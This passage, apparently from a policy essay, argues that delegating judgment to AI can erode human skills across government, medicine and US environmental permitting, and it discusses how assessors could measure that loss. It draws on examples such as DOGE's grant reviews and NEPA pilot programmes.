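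Professional associations could survey their members about AI in a similar way. The results would be less reliable, because a doctor who has stopped questioning the software may not realise it, whereas anyone can see a dam. The associations would also need to run some tests in which members work without AI.

### People who choose to delegate

People usually choose to delegate judgment to AI and often benefit from it, unlike people living beside a river that a factory pollutes. An official who delegates gets through a backlog, and claimants hear back sooner. This difference matters, but it is smaller than it seems, because most environmental harm also comes from useful activities. Dutch farms produce food and British Columbia's wells produce gas, but governments regulate them because some of the harm falls on other people.

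Delegation can also harm people who didn't choose it. The museums and scholars who lost their grants had no say in whether DOGE used a chatbot to judge their work. A trainee can't choose which cases the office has already given to software. A hospital that kept its doctors' skills in practice may have to lend those doctors to a hospital that didn't. Each person who delegates agrees only to their own part of the total, as Kahn's railway passengers did.

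Some delegation harms hardly anyone but the person who delegates. A driver who lets an app choose every route may lose her sense of direction. An assessor would have no good reason to study that loss unless other people depended on her to find the way, as they would if she drove an ambulance.

The benefits still belong in the assessment. An assessor who recorded only lost skill would find harm in almost every AI system, even one that detected cancers doctors had missed or paid claimants a month earlier.

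### When AI decides better

Losing a skill may do no harm if software can do the same work better. Few people regret that bank clerks no longer add up figures by hand. Someone who wants a correct benefit decision might accept one made by software, whereas no machine could replace wild salmon for someone who values them.

This objection would be conclusive if AI systems made no mistakes, or if anybody could spot their mistakes. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it because the draft cited research that didn't exist. The responsible minister, quoted in Rest of World, thought the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them. A reader can catch a false citation by looking it up, but has to be able to judge disability to catch a badly reasoned refusal of a disability claim.

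One AI system can check another, and this will be the cheapest way to catch many errors. But two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide which is right.

Better AI therefore reduces the number of competent people a society needs, though not to zero. In the caseworker example, sixteen systems decide 360,000 cases a year. Suppose the state wants people to decide 2% of those cases again without seeing the system's answer. That is 7,200 cases, or full-time work for about 15 caseworkers. If the systems were wrong 1% of the time, the sample would include about 72 errors, which is enough to notice a problem. The state would need 720 caseworkers to take over all 360,000 cases during a long failure, in addition to the 280 who handle the remaining cases. More reliable AI makes such a failure less likely, but the state would still need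 just as many people if one happened.

There are also reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision. Someone facing prison may want a judge who can listen to her, explain the sentence and answer for it. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* makes a similar argument about environmental reviews. The centre describes public comments as one of the few ways communities and Tribes can contribute directly to federal decisions, and wants human experts to remain responsible for legal and scientific judgments.

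Courts can hold people responsible even after they have delegated nearly all of the thinking. In the grants case, the government claimed that ChatGPT had only provided "context" for its decisions. Ascher reports that the court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. But officials can be legally responsible for a decision without being able to explain it. If they couldn't have judged a grant without the chatbot, they can only repeat the chatbot's reasons.

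This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. It is a good reason to keep judges who can decide a sentence themselves, but a poor reason to keep staff to check whether an applicant's income is below a limit, since a claimant wrongly refused housing benefit gets little comfort from the fact that a person made the mistake.

### Retraining while teachers remain

Unlike the extinction of a fish species, the loss of a skill can be reversed. After the Norwegian endoscopists stopped using AI, their unaided results were close to what they had been before they started. If most skills recover like that, governments can reasonably let delegation go ahead and reverse it when tests show a loss. Retraining would take time and money, and offices would have to take some cases back from the software so that people could practise.

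This works only while people who can teach the skill remain. Suppose the state's 1,000 caseworkers have 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, and the state stops training new ones. Twenty-five retire each year. After 20 years, 500 are left, and the state could restore the workforce if each of them trained one newcomer. After 36 years, 100 are left. Each would have to train about ten newcomers, and all 100 will have retired within four years.

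Nelson writes that predicting cumulative harm is especially important where the damage may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone detects it, as with polluted groundwater. The loss of a skill is reversible at first, but may become irreversible as the people who can teach it retire. An assessor could therefore count the people who can teach the skill and the years they have left before retiring, as well as the people who can do the work. For the first two decades in this example, light monitoring would probably be enough.

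### Assessors who need the skill themselves

Losing judgment can make the loss harder to assess, whereas losing salmon doesn't make a biologist worse at counting them. An assessor usually needs some judgment to recognise good judgment in others, and may have lost it for the same reasons as the people being assessed. This matters most for decisions that, unlike those made during colonoscopies, can't be checked in a laboratory. These include at least part of environmental review, for which US agencies have begun to use AI.

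In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality published a plan that included automating permitting work. Government Executive (2025) noted that it wasn't yet clear how the plan would fit with staff cuts and the rollback of NEPA. On 30 September, the Interior Secretary launched a wider AI programme for his department (Richards, 2025, *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*). His order calls for more AI in decision-making but keeps a "human in the loop", according to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, the department's chief AI officer, McMaster (2025), also promised "meaningful human oversight".

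By late 2025, some agencies were running pilots that used AI to draft impact statements, according to *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025). Saren asks whether a court should treat an AI-generated statement as the agency's own judgment or as expert evidence. The answer could matter a good deal after *Seven County*, because courts now defer to agencies on the assumption that somebody there exercised judgment.

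Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes the largest published test, which the laboratory ran with OpenAI. Nineteen experts built 102 drafting tasks from real impact statements, and AI agents searched the source documents, wrote a section and then revised it. The laboratory called the results promising but said the systems still needed human oversight. Slides from the Department of Energy, which sponsors the work, give the experts' estimate that such agents could save at most one to five hours on each subsection, or about 15% of the drafting time, which would leave people doing most of the work.

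The federal government is also paying for tools that agencies will use in live reviews. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that three agencies will share about $14 million.

| Agency | Funding | What the AI is meant to do | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers | $7.1 million | Automate routine steps in environmental reviews | More than 42,000 hours a year, or 21 full-time staff |
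| Coast Guard | $4.8 million | File documents for bridge permits and scan older ones for effects on related projects | Hundreds of hours for applicants |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | $2.8 million | Draft the repeated parts of environmental assessments and help decide which projects need a full impact statement | 3 to 60 days per assessment, and up to half the cost |

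Emily Domenech, who runs the federal council that awarded the money, said the tools replace mundane tasks, such as copying text from one spreadsheet to another, and leave the experts' review in place. That seems right for most of the Coast Guard's forms but less convincing for NTIA's tool, because a project needs a full impact statement if its effects might be significant, and deciding that is one of the main judgments a NEPA reviewer makes. The Coast Guard's system is also meant to find out how one project affects others, which is part of cumulative analysis.

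These tests and purchases don't show that any agency's reviewers have lost skill, but they suggest how it could happen. Bloomberg Government reports that Domenech wants staff to spend their time on the hardest reviews or on checking what the AI produces. Current staff learned to recognize a good analysis by writing analyses themselves, but their successors may start by checking the AI's work without that experience.

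NAEP warned its members in 2026 that agencies were receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations and generic content. Its slides include a sample paragraph that repeats that wetlands are important but contains no facts about any particular wetland. An experienced reviewer would reject it at once, but a reviewer who had seen hundreds like it might think it normal.

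Suppose that in 2040 Congress wants to know whether federal analysts can still judge cumulative effects without AI. Assessors ask a sample of analysts to work unaided, and graders compare the results with impact statements from 2010 to decide which are better. If the graders also learned from AI-drafted statements, they may give the best marks to work that resembles those statements. The test could then produce its most reassuring results when the loss was greatest. An AI system could do the grading, but nobody could confirm its marks.

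This is worse than shifting baselines among fishers, because a scientist who finds an old logbook can still read how large the catches were. The impact statements from 2010 will still exist in 2040, but only people who know how to judge them will be able to tell how good they are.

Part of the problem can be solved, because some of what analysts do is prediction. An assessor could give them the file for a dam built in 2000, with the later records removed, and ask what would happen to the salmon. If the analysts didn't already know the outcome, comparing their answers with the actual counts would show whether they could still predict the effects of a dam. That comparison takes no special judgment, but it wouldn't show whether the analysts could decide how much harm to the salmon was too much. To test that, assessors would need people who had learned to make such decisions without AI, and those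 people would become harder to find the longer the assessors waited.
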